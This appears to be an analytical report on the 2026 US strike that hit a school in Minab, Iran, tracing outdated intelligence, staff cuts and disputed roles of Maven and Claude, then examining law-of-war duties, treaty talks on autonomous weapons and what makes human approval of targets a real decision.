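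Later counts are lower. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor put the toll at 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, although the categories it lists add up to 155. Airwars spent months confirming identities and, according to AP, arrived at 157 names: 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, 26 of whom worked at the school. Airwars puts the total number of deaths between 157 and 168, with 95 to 111 people injured. Its count is the most useful of these because it is based on names that others can check.

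### The label, the note and the warnings

The school building once belonged to the base next door, which houses part of the navy of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show that a fence separating the building from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing an analysis of satellite imagery, dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and notes a play area visible on Google Earth from 2017. The old military description had been false for years by the time of the strike, though the exact date it became false is unknown because it is unclear when the school opened.

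People briefed on the military's preliminary findings told the New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the US armed forces, still had the building coded as a military target. They said the DIA passed that coding to Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war, where officers used it to create the strike coordinates. Just Security, an online forum on national-security law, traces the classification to the years when the building was part of the base. The DIA had historically paid less attention to Iran's navy than to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. That may explain why the entry went uncorrected for so long, though investigators in March did not yet know whether the agency held newer information.

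A US official told AP that an analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the finding did not spread across the intelligence and military staffs and never reached the people developing targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, dates the analyst's note to 2019. According to a summary by the partisan newsletter writer Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that the analyst had logged the finding in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database.

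Several later checks could have made up for the lost note. When DIA data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to update them with satellite imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Former military officials described two more checks to Albergotti (2026) for the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Military lawyers scrutinise CENTCOM's standing target list, and reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who spots an anomaly can send the images to software that compares them with older ones. It is unknown whether anyone did so for Minab. A reviewer who saw only a recent picture beside an old description would have had little reason to question the description.

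The most serious allegation, from Cohen's sources, is that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on targets in Iran was severely out of date, and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, relaying CNN's reporting, describes alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform that called for someone to re-verify old intelligence.

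If this account is right, the commanders could have known that the file might be wrong without knowing about the school. But it is unclear from the reports whether the Minab entry had its own alert or whether commanders set aside the warnings for a large batch of targets at once. Dismissing a warning about this particular building is a different decision from accepting a general risk of outdated files, and an investigator would have to ask different questions about each.

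The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose work might have caught the error. In late 2022 Congress directed it to create the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told AP that Pete Hegseth sharply reduced the office's size after becoming defense secretary and that it stopped updating the no-strike lists. According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, the Pentagon reduced its civilian-harm staff by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. A former Pentagon official told AP that the bombing was a natural result of these cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

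That conclusion is plausible but hard to prove. Bryant also said that people at the Pentagon knew the no-strike list was out of date when he worked there, and the wrong label had survived several years in which Hegseth had no part. A team of ten would still have had to find Minab in an enormous list. But the cuts did remove people whose specific job was to look for evidence that a target was civilian.

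Staff also had far less time to finalise targets than in earlier conflicts, with more than 1,000 to hit in the first 24 hours. Erfan reports that the order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February.

Failures like this can happen without new technology. The New York Times recalled that in 1999 the CIA, relying on old maps, wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and they ordered a strike that killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were "spread thin".

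### Conflicting accounts of AI's part

Public statements about AI and the school changed considerably between March and September. In March, US officials told The New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame. The officials thought this was unlikely and that the strike probably resulted from a common human error. A week later, Albergotti's sources said AI would probably not have made this mistake. They said the school was part of a fixed site on a list compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. They also said software could have caught the changes in the imagery, and even an internet search would have found the school.

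CNN's July account emphasized commanders who overrode warnings. By September, Bloomberg's investigation, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's review, listed overreliance on AI, outdated intelligence and staff cuts among the causes. Staff had used Palantir's Maven to cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some CENTCOM personnel reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. The title of Erfan's summary goes beyond this evidence. The Pentagon has not officially blamed AI or anything else, and a spokesperson said only that the incident remained under investigation.

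The March and September accounts conflict less than they seem to. Officials in March addressed whether a program had mistaken a school for a military building, and the available evidence suggests that people made that mistake years earlier. The September account concerns the later failure to check for it. A human error can stay in a database because staff believe that software is checking for such errors.

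The September account is harder to reconcile with CNN's. In the September account, staff assumed that a system would warn them, while CNN's describes commanders who received warnings and ignored them. Both can be true if they concern different people or different systems. CNN's sources spoke of alerts in a target-development platform and databases, and it is unclear whether those alerts also appeared in Maven. If they did not, the staff who worked in Maven may never have seen the warnings that commanders ignored. Logs from the two systems could settle this, but nobody has published them.

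Reports also disagree about what Anthropic's Claude did inside Maven.

- The New York Times wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.
- Albergotti describes a narrower job, scanning and summarising documents.
- The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, far more than the "hundreds" in the Washington Post's account of Maven and Claude together.

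Even the largest figure does not show that Claude suggested the school. A target that had been on a list for years did not need to be suggested again, although a program might still have ranked it or summarised its file.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has a good case on the data, since the DIA owned the wrong entry. Its statement about identifying deficiencies matters more, because some of the people using Maven apparently believed that the system did this. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-review the underlying intelligence and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". These additions fall short of the near-admission that Erfan sees in them, because companies often improve a product after an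 accident that was not their fault, but they do suggest that Maven lacked such a check in February. If so, someone at Palantir or in the armed forces was responsible for telling users what the system did not do, and no public account identifies that person.

### The Pentagon's unpublished investigation

The military knew early on that it had probably hit the school. After a strike, it normally carries out a battle damage assessment in three phases, the first two of which cover basic questions such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. Cohen reports that analysts completed these two phases within a week and that the results indicated the United States was responsible. On 11 March The New York Times published the preliminary finding of a targeting mistake based on outdated data, and two officials confirmed US responsibility to The Intercept. The next day Human Rights Watch,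 in *Iran* (2026), argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

The third phase is a full review of the imagery and other intelligence, usually by the DIA. As of early July, nobody had ordered one. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike and suspected a political motive. About a year earlier, a DIA review of US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted Trump's claim that they had "obliterated" Iran's capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. A US official, however, told CNN that nobody had ordered a review because the strike called for an inquiry by someone unconnected to any agency that had a role in it.

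That is a reasonable argument for not letting the DIA, whose own data were wrong, judge the case. It does not explain why the agency could not supply evidence to someone else, and it applies equally to CENTCOM. In March the Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside CENTCOM, whom it has not named. According to members of Congress, the general submitted a first version of the report in April. CENTCOM, whose officers created the coordinates, has held it since. One of Cohen's sources said CENTCOM had "locked down" the investigation, and only a handful of officers may read the interviews with those involved, although commanders still launching strikes could have learned from them. The US official said the report was delayed because failures that went back years and involved many layers needed further examination.

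Officials have said very little on the record. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, told the House Armed Services Committee that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose" and that "mistakes are made" (Lotz 2026, *UN report*, Axios). According to AP, he also told reporters, "I don't think it was us". In July he accepted that old intelligence might have been the cause, but doubted that any report could be conclusive and suggested, without evidence, that images of missile fragments might be AI-generated. Hegseth said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right".

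Members of Congress have pressed for more information. In March, more than 120 Democrats wrote to Hegseth to ask how the military was using AI in Iran and whether the Pentagon would investigate the strike as a war crime. On 13 July, lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). About two dozen Democratic senators asked Hegseth and Cooper for an unclassified account of what went wrong. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's Armed Services and Intelligence committees, told AP that Congress had not received enough information. After a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained its operation within a month. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the Minab report had been nearly complete for months.

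### The UN mission's finding

The fullest public judgement so far comes from the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on the Islamic Republic of Iran, which the Human Rights Council created in 2022 to investigate Iran's repression of protesters. Its report, A/HRC/63/61, dated 14 September 2026, covers both that repression and the war. Applying a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", the mission concluded that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects at Minab. It made the same finding about a strike the same day on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd, where 22 people died. CENTCOM denies carrying out the Lamerd attack.

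The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or spillover from the attack on the base. This is consistent with reports that the DIA had coded the building itself as a target, but it does not mean that anyone knew children were inside. The mission found no evidence of military use and held that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the building was a military objective. It also went beyond a finding of carelessness, writing that the US directed the strikes at the school "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" (quoted in Reuters, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, 2026).

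The mission attributes awareness of the risk to a country, but awareness is a state of mind, so some particular person must have had it. The commanders in CNN's account are the obvious candidates, because a warning that files are badly out of date implies that some of the buildings may have changed. However, the finding names no one, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than the proof a criminal court needs to convict.

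Reuters also reports, from the same document, that the United States relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. Lotz's article on the report does not mention this claim, which fits poorly with the accounts of a fixed target from an old list. If this claim is correct, whoever supplied the intelligence is another contributor to identify, and stale data is only part of the explanation.

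The mission's evidence is stronger on the physical facts than on the American decision. It interviewed 73 people for the whole report, much of which concerns the crackdown on protests, and used satellite imagery, videos and expert information. It also examined 75 documents from the Iranian government, which has its own interest in the case. UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026) records the mission's chair, the Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain, telling the Council on 21 September that the findings captured only part of the violations and that further investigation was needed. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. Its view of what American officers knew presumably rests, then, on information that was already public.

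The UN fact-finding mission cannot bring criminal cases, as the Singapore broadcaster CNA noted in *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission called on the United States to compensate the victims fully and ensure that such acts do not happen again, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The White House dismissed the Council's work as "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. In the statements quoted in AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, neither disputed a specific fact about Minab.

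### Who did what, and what is still unknown

| Actor | What it did or knew | Source | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Coded the school building as a military target and passed the coding to CENTCOM | The New York Times | Whether it held newer information |
| An unnamed analyst | Recognised the school in 2019 and logged it in an unconnected system | AP; The Decoder; Erfan, summarising Bloomberg | Who read the note, and who could have corrected the main database |
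| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Supplies the imagery that officers use to update old targets | The New York Times | Whether anyone asked it to re-check Minab |
| CENTCOM targeting officers | Created the coordinates from outdated data | The New York Times | Who had to verify the data, and why that did not happen |
| Senior commanders | Reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence and approved the strikes | Cohen; The New Arab | Their names, and whether a warning concerned this building |
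| Defense Secretary Hegseth | Cut the civilian-harm staff | AP; Erfan | Whether a full team would have reviewed the site |
| Palantir | Supplied Maven, which some staff expected to flag stale data; denies responsibility for the data | Erfan | What users had learned about Maven's limits |
| Anthropic | Supplied Claude, which worked within Maven; accounts of its tasks differ | The New York Times; Albergotti; The Decoder | Whether Claude processed anything about the school |
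| The launching crew | Fired the Tomahawks | YAC News | Which vessel, and what the crew knew about the target |
| The investigating general | Submitted a first report in April | Cohen | The general's name, the findings, and whom they hold responsible |

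## Assigning authority before an attack

The public account of Minab does not name the commanders who approved the strike or anyone who had a duty to correct the old database entry. The law had assigned some of these duties long before February 2026, mostly by function, to people who plan, decide, command or advise. Each state decides which ranks and posts hold those functions. How well it has done so largely determines whether an investigator can find someone to question.

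### The people named in Additional Protocol I

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which adds to the Geneva Conventions for wars between states. Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions, which include verifying targets and choosing weapons that limit civilian harm. This applies to a sergeant who picks a target alone in the field as well as to a general who signs a target list. Because the article also covers those who plan, it applies to staff officers who plan an attack without approving it.

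Some governments disliked how far down the chain of command these duties might reach. When Switzerland ratified the Protocol in 1982, it accepted them only for commanders at battalion or group level and above, a reservation it withdrew in 2005. Under that limit, an investigator would have known exactly where to start, but the junior officers who make the decision when a target appears suddenly would have been exempt.

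It is less clear whether the engineer who sets a program's threshold "plans" an attack. In the warehouse example she did so in a loose sense, because her setting helped determine which buildings became candidates. But Article 57 concerns particular attacks, and she may have chosen the setting months earlier without one in mind. The better reading is that the officer who adopts the setting for a campaign takes on the duty, and that the engineer shares it only if she adjusts the software for an operation under way.

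Article 57 also requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The drafters did not specify who must do this, so the duty presumably falls on anyone able to stop the attack. An alert that a file is out of date does not by itself make a mistake apparent, but it should prompt the planners to verify the target again, as is their duty. The force therefore needs to decide before an attack who receives such alerts and what that person must do next.

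Articles 86 and 87 deal with commanders. States must require them to prevent breaches by their subordinates and by "other persons under their control", to suppress any that occur, and to report them. A contractor's engineer working inside a military headquarters may be under a commander's control in this sense, but a colleague at the company's offices probably is not. Article 86 also addresses superiors who fail to act, which matters mainly for criminal liability.

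Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders "at the appropriate level". The adviser has no veto, so the commander still makes the decision. The treaty does not require advisers for the people who build or configure software, although they make decisions with legal consequences, such as how strong a match must be before the program marks a building as military.

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article names only the state and does not specify which office carries out the review, who may overrule it, or whether outsiders see the result.

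### States outside the Protocol

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not, so it did not bind any of the main parties to the 2026 war. India, Pakistan and Türkiye have not joined either. All six states are still bound by customary international law, which arises from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it.

In 2005 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which monitors compliance with the Geneva Conventions, published a study of which rules of war had become customary law. It listed target verification, the responsibility of commanders and the provision of legal advisers as customary rules, but did not list weapons review as a separate rule. The United States criticised the study's methods, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions and reviews its weapons under its own directives.

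The ICRC's version of the customary rule requires "each party to the conflict" to verify targets, whereas Article 57 puts that duty on the people who plan or decide on an attack. A state outside the Protocol can therefore accept the customary rule without accepting that the law assigns the duty to particular people, so its own manuals have to assign it. Since a revision in July 2023, the Pentagon's law-of-war manual has required commanders and other decision-makers to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

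Türkiye explained its position as a non-party on 4 September 2026, at the end of UN talks on autonomous weapons. According to a machine-generated UN transcript, its delegate accepted a paragraph on legal reviews only on the understanding that each state would conduct them "in accordance with its own obligations". The delegate added that joining the consensus did not mean recognising the text as settled customary law.

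### From functions to posts

Armed forces assign these functions to specific posts mainly through rules of engagement and orders that delegate the authority to strike. Suppose the joint force commander in the warehouse example keeps the authority to approve planned targets near hospitals and delegates approval of other planned targets to the air component commander. The air component commander then delegates approval of targets that appear without warning to the senior officer on duty in the operations centre. Each order may also set conditions, such as a limit on estimated civilian casualties or a requirement for two independent sources.

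These orders are the best evidence of who had authority at a given time, but armed forces keep most of them secret. The orders also change, so an investigator needs the version in force at the time of the strike. A commander may delegate more widely as the pace of operations increases, then take the power back after a strike goes wrong. A commander who delegates the power to approve attacks must still supervise how subordinates use it.

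### What three states assign

The House committee proposed to widen Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, which was reissued in January 2023. The directive requires designs that leave room for human judgement and assigns tasks to named offices. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development. The same officials must approve them again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these approvals in cases of urgent military need.

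Anyone asking who let such a weapon into service can therefore start with a short list of offices. The directive is much less help with software like Maven, because it excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. It does cover semi-autonomous weapons, including those that point out possible targets to an operator. So a targeting function built into a drone may fall within the directive when a similar function in a headquarters program does not.

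Britain's policy, by contrast, covers software that only advises. Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, applies to AI throughout defence. It creates the post of Responsible AI Senior Officer in each main defence organisation, whose holder must ensure that the organisation's AI follows the policy. Projects also need an assessment of their ethical risks, and riskier ones need approval at a higher level.

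An inquiry can ask the holder of the British post why the force accepted a tool with known weaknesses. But this officer does not approve strikes and may never have heard of the warehouse. The duty officer who approved the strike holds authority under a separate set of orders. If the two sets do not refer to each other, each officer can reasonably assume that the other dealt with the program's limits.

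In a 2019 paper for the UN expert group, Australia set out a layered "system of control" for weapons, running from design, testing and legal review through training and rules of engagement to evaluation after use. The system usefully shows that many people exercise control at different times. But because it describes control of weapons, it does not cover a separate program that helps choose their targets.

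### A responsible chain of command

The international texts on military AI use nearly the same phrase about authority. It first gained general acceptance under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2019 its member states endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One of them calls for operating these weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control". The principles are not binding and cover only weapons.

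The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) calls for the use of military AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control". Its description of AI includes systems that generate recommendations, so it covers decision-support systems. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but it creates no legal obligations.

The Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, a body of experts that the Dutch government set up in 2023, also looked beyond weapons. Its non-binding September 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, recommends building human responsibility into systems and institutions from the start instead of looking for it after something goes wrong.

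The shared phrase has some legal content. Article 43 of Additional Protocol I requires a state's armed forces to be under a command responsible to the state for its subordinates' conduct. In a chain of command that satisfies this rule, someone at each level answers to the next. But the phrase doesn't determine which level verifies a target or maintains a database, so a force could comply with it while leaving both tasks unassigned. The word "human" also adds little. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, pointed out in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that chains of command "will and must always be human".

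### The treaty talks in Geneva

The CCW's members set up an expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible instrument. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), went further than the guiding principles. States would have to ensure "individual accountability" for the use of these weapons, including through the same responsible chain of human command and control. They should have a human assess the legal obligations, train people throughout the chain, and review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Reviewing modifications matters for software because an update can change a program that has already passed its legal review.

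Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) is a statement Bonnie Docherty made to the group on 1 September. She singled out a paragraph of the later draft that required oversight by a "responsible chain of command" and assurances that only a human could change the system's targets and mission parameters. That restriction would help to identify people, since a human would have made every change of target. Docherty also wanted the word "human" attached to both judgement and control. Delegates were by then discussing the phrase "control and human judgment". Greece said in another United Nations transcript that it could accept this phrase because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

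The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The following week, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to a preparatory meeting and listed measures on responsibility and accountability among its elements. The meeting's transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia argued that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. If each state does so, an investigator has no common standard for judging a particular chain of command.

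ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) criticised the July draft for dropping a rule that would have limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects are military only because of their use, location or purpose, which can change. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. Without the limit, a force that sends autonomous weapons against buildings such as the warehouse needs someone to keep checking what the buildings are for, which makes it more important to assign that job.

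The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target, with fatal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". At the closing session, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished between officers picking out a particular formation and officers giving the machine a class of targets to choose from. Giving the machine a class does not exempt it from the definition. The distinction helps identify who made the decision, because an officer who names a formation has selected the target, while one who names "armoured vehicles" has left the selection to the software.

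In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari argues that this definition may cover more than states intended. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The adopted text requires only that the components operate together. In a network where any sensor or analytical program may send data to any weapon, something that is not a weapon might then count as part of one and need a review under Article 36.

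The member states held their review conference in Geneva in November, where a majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account by a supporter of a treaty, describes how the text changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed, reportedly because Russia objected to them.

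The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate for the expert group to work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia maintained that existing law was enough, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. Any of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision. Before 2029, the talks are therefore unlikely to produce binding rules on who must hold authority, and such rules might still leave out software that only recommends targets.

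### Duties without a holder

Even careful orders usually name a post rather than a person. An order that "the senior officer on duty may approve" a strike establishes which post has the authority, but not who was on duty at a given time, whether a deputy was standing in, or whether the officer had handed over to the next shift before the missile was launched. A duty roster can supply these details if the force keeps it. Identifying the people responsible is harder when a decision takes several days, because the officer who checked the imagery and the one who approved the strike may have held the same post at different times.

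Data maintenance is harder to assign because it has no obvious moment of decision. After NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal wrote that a commander "must set up an effective intelligence gathering system". It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible for the strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because officials of another agency had given them the wrong information. Together, these views make the commander responsible for having a system but give little guidance on who is responsible when the faulty part belongs to someone else.

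The Minab case has the same structure. The Defense Intelligence Agency held the wrong entry and Central Command used it. Neither commands the other, and within the Pentagon only the secretary of defense has authority over both. An admiral can order his own staff to re-check a building, but he cannot reorganise the agency's database. Unless someone at the top makes one office responsible for passing corrections between systems, an analyst's note can remain where she logged it even if no one disobeys an order.

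Responsibility for setting thresholds is even less clearly assigned. Engineers may regard a threshold as a technical setting, while officers may assume that it came with the product. Since the threshold fixes how much doubt the force will accept about a target, setting it is a commander's decision under any sensible reading of Article 57. The order that delegates strike authority would be a natural place to record the threshold and the name of the officer who accepted it.

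Weapons review might have caught some of these problems, since a reviewer can ask how old the data may be and who will maintain them. But a state can argue that a program which only recommends targets is neither a weapon nor a "means or method of warfare". That argument is weak for software that largely determines what a force attacks, because "method" ordinarily covers the way a force selects its targets. Sari's reading offers another ground for requiring review, but only where the program feeds an autonomous weapon. A Tomahawk aimed at coordinates that people have approved is probably not an autonomous weapon, so the software behind such a strike could escape review under Sari's reading as well.

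### Spelling out responsibilities in advance

In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), Marta Bo, Laura Bruun and Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) observed that states all agreed humans must remain responsible but had said little about how this would work in practice. They wanted states to specify who is responsible for what, from development to use, and what standard of conduct the law expects of each person. A "responsible chain of command" would then be a list of tasks and the people assigned to them. They also wanted states to make it possible to trace an outcome back to the people involved. Their study concerned autonomous weapons, but the proposal suits decision-support systems at least as well, because more people contribute to the result.

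SIPRI has since turned to procurement. A notice published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, for a March 2026 briefing on that work described procurement as the stage at which armed forces carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. A contract could settle whether the supplier must warn users about stale data, a point on which Palantir and some Maven users apparently disagreed.

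Officers have a serious objection to fixed lists. Operations move faster than paperwork, headquarters lose communications, and people are killed or replaced in the middle of a task. A force that could attack only when the listed person was available would lose opportunities and might endanger its own troops. Commanders also rely on subordinates to use their initiative when the plan no longer fits. A detailed list can also encourage people to ignore problems outside their part of it.

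This is a good argument against lists of names, and against requiring the same approvals for a fleeting target as for a planned one. It is a weaker argument against assigning tasks to posts with rules for succession, which armed forces already do for command. When a captain takes over from a wounded major, everyone knows that authority has passed, and the same rule could cover the power to change a threshold or override a warning. The need for speed also doesn't justify leaving slower work, such as correcting records, unassigned. At Minab, a named office would have had years between the analyst's note and the strike to correct one entry.

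## When a human approval counts as a decision

An order can name the post that approves a strike, and a roster can show which officer held it that night, but neither proves that the officer decided anything. The officer in the warehouse example may have opened the folder, compared its photographs with recent ones and thought about her answer, or she may have clicked "approve" on the fortieth target of her shift after reading only the title. If the system records only her name and the time, an investigator cannot tell which happened.

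Governments answer worries about autonomous weapons by promising to keep a human in the loop. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) call such broad policies misleading, because a person can make the final decision and still contribute very little to the result.

### Deciding or ratifying

The international lawyers Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, argue that decision-support software leaves people in place but changes their job. They have more decisions to make and less time for each. The software also encourages them to rely on it for some of their thinking, because a polished interface hides the calculations and the old data. Operators end up "ratifying outputs rather than independently interrogating underlying intelligence". Woodcock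 and Dorsey defend the delays and handovers that planners tend to see as waste, because these give people time to verify, doubt and consider the law.

They also expect the law's standards to loosen. Under IHL, commanders are judged by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. If very fast approvals become normal, they may start to seem reasonable, and only precautions that fit that pace may count as "feasible".

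The argument includes a good description of the pressures on approvers, but no measurements of how long officers spent on each approval or how often they refused one. Its claim about ratification is therefore an inference from the pace of operations and the design of the software.

Similar concerns reached Congress on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that cannot legislate. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed the erosion of meaningful human control as a concern. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio's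 *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

On the opposing view, a commander who signs has decided, whatever tools she used. A staff officer who draws the map for an attack has not ordered it. The law often treats signatures this way, and a person who signs a contract without reading it is normally bound by it. Counting hurried approvals as decisions also prevents commanders from escaping responsibility by rushing.

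A variation on this view places the decision earlier. In a footnote on Israel's Lavender system in *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite a Washington Post investigation and conclude that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They read the use of Lavender as reflecting the level of confidence that commanders had accepted. Accepting that level was also a decision, but it covered thousands of people at once without judging whether any particular man belonged to an armed group.

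Civilian courts have sometimes examined whether the person who formally approved a decision actually made it. In 1936 the US Supreme Court considered a complaint that the secretary of agriculture had fixed prices at livestock markets without considering the evidence. "The one who decides must hear," the court held, although assistants could sift and summarise the material for him. Five years later it ruled that lawyers should not have questioned the secretary about how he reached his conclusion, which makes it hard to prove that an official approved a decision without considering the evidence. In 2023 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a German credit-scoring agency, that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on it when granting or refusing a loan. None of these rulings applies to targeting, but the European one shows that a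 court can treat the people who produce a score as making a decision, even when someone else makes the final choice.

The two views can be reconciled because they concern different things. A signature shows who had authority and who must explain the strike, but not who concluded that the warehouse held missiles. A sensible rule would presume that the signer made the decision, unless the evidence shows that something outside her control prevented her from making it. An officer who had a free hour to read the folder but never opened it chose to approve the strike without it. If her commander allowed thirty seconds per target, the commander decided how much checking she could do. No treaty contains this rule, but it addresses the worry about hurrying by making whoever sets the pace answerable for it.

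### Information, time, competence and the power to refuse

An approver needs the facts that could change her answer, not everything in the file: what the target is, how recent the evidence is, who disagreed, and what nobody has checked. She also needs at least one source that does not come through the same software. If the program's recommendation and the summary she checks it against both come from one old database entry, she is comparing the entry with itself. Douer and Meyer ask whether a person should be responsible at all when every piece of information arrives through a system she cannot check. The approver usually should not be, if she had no other source and no way to demand one. This reasoning does not apply to the people who built or accepted that arrangement.

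According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the best designs against automation bias make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. More explanation from the software does not necessarily help, because explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. The date of the last photograph may therefore be more useful to the approver than a fluent paragraph on why a building looks like a missile store.

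Time is the easiest condition to calculate. The first day in Iran involved 1,000 targets, or one every 86 seconds. At that pace, ten teams working in parallel without a break would have had about 14 minutes per target. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports of about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, which would give ten teams eleven and a half minutes per target. They also cite reports of a Pentagon ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour, which would give ten teams 36 seconds per target. Giving each target 14 minutes at that rate would take about 240 teams.

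These sums are only a rough guide, because officers may have approved many of the targets in advance. If the same ten teams had started twenty days before the campaign and worked ten hours a day, they would have had two hours for each of the 1,000 targets. An investigator therefore needs the times of the approvals as well as the times of the strikes. A force cannot spread the final check over several weeks, because that check is meant to catch recent changes. The time needed also depends on what is in doubt, since an officer can notice in fourteen minutes that a photograph is old but probably cannot find out who rents a warehouse.

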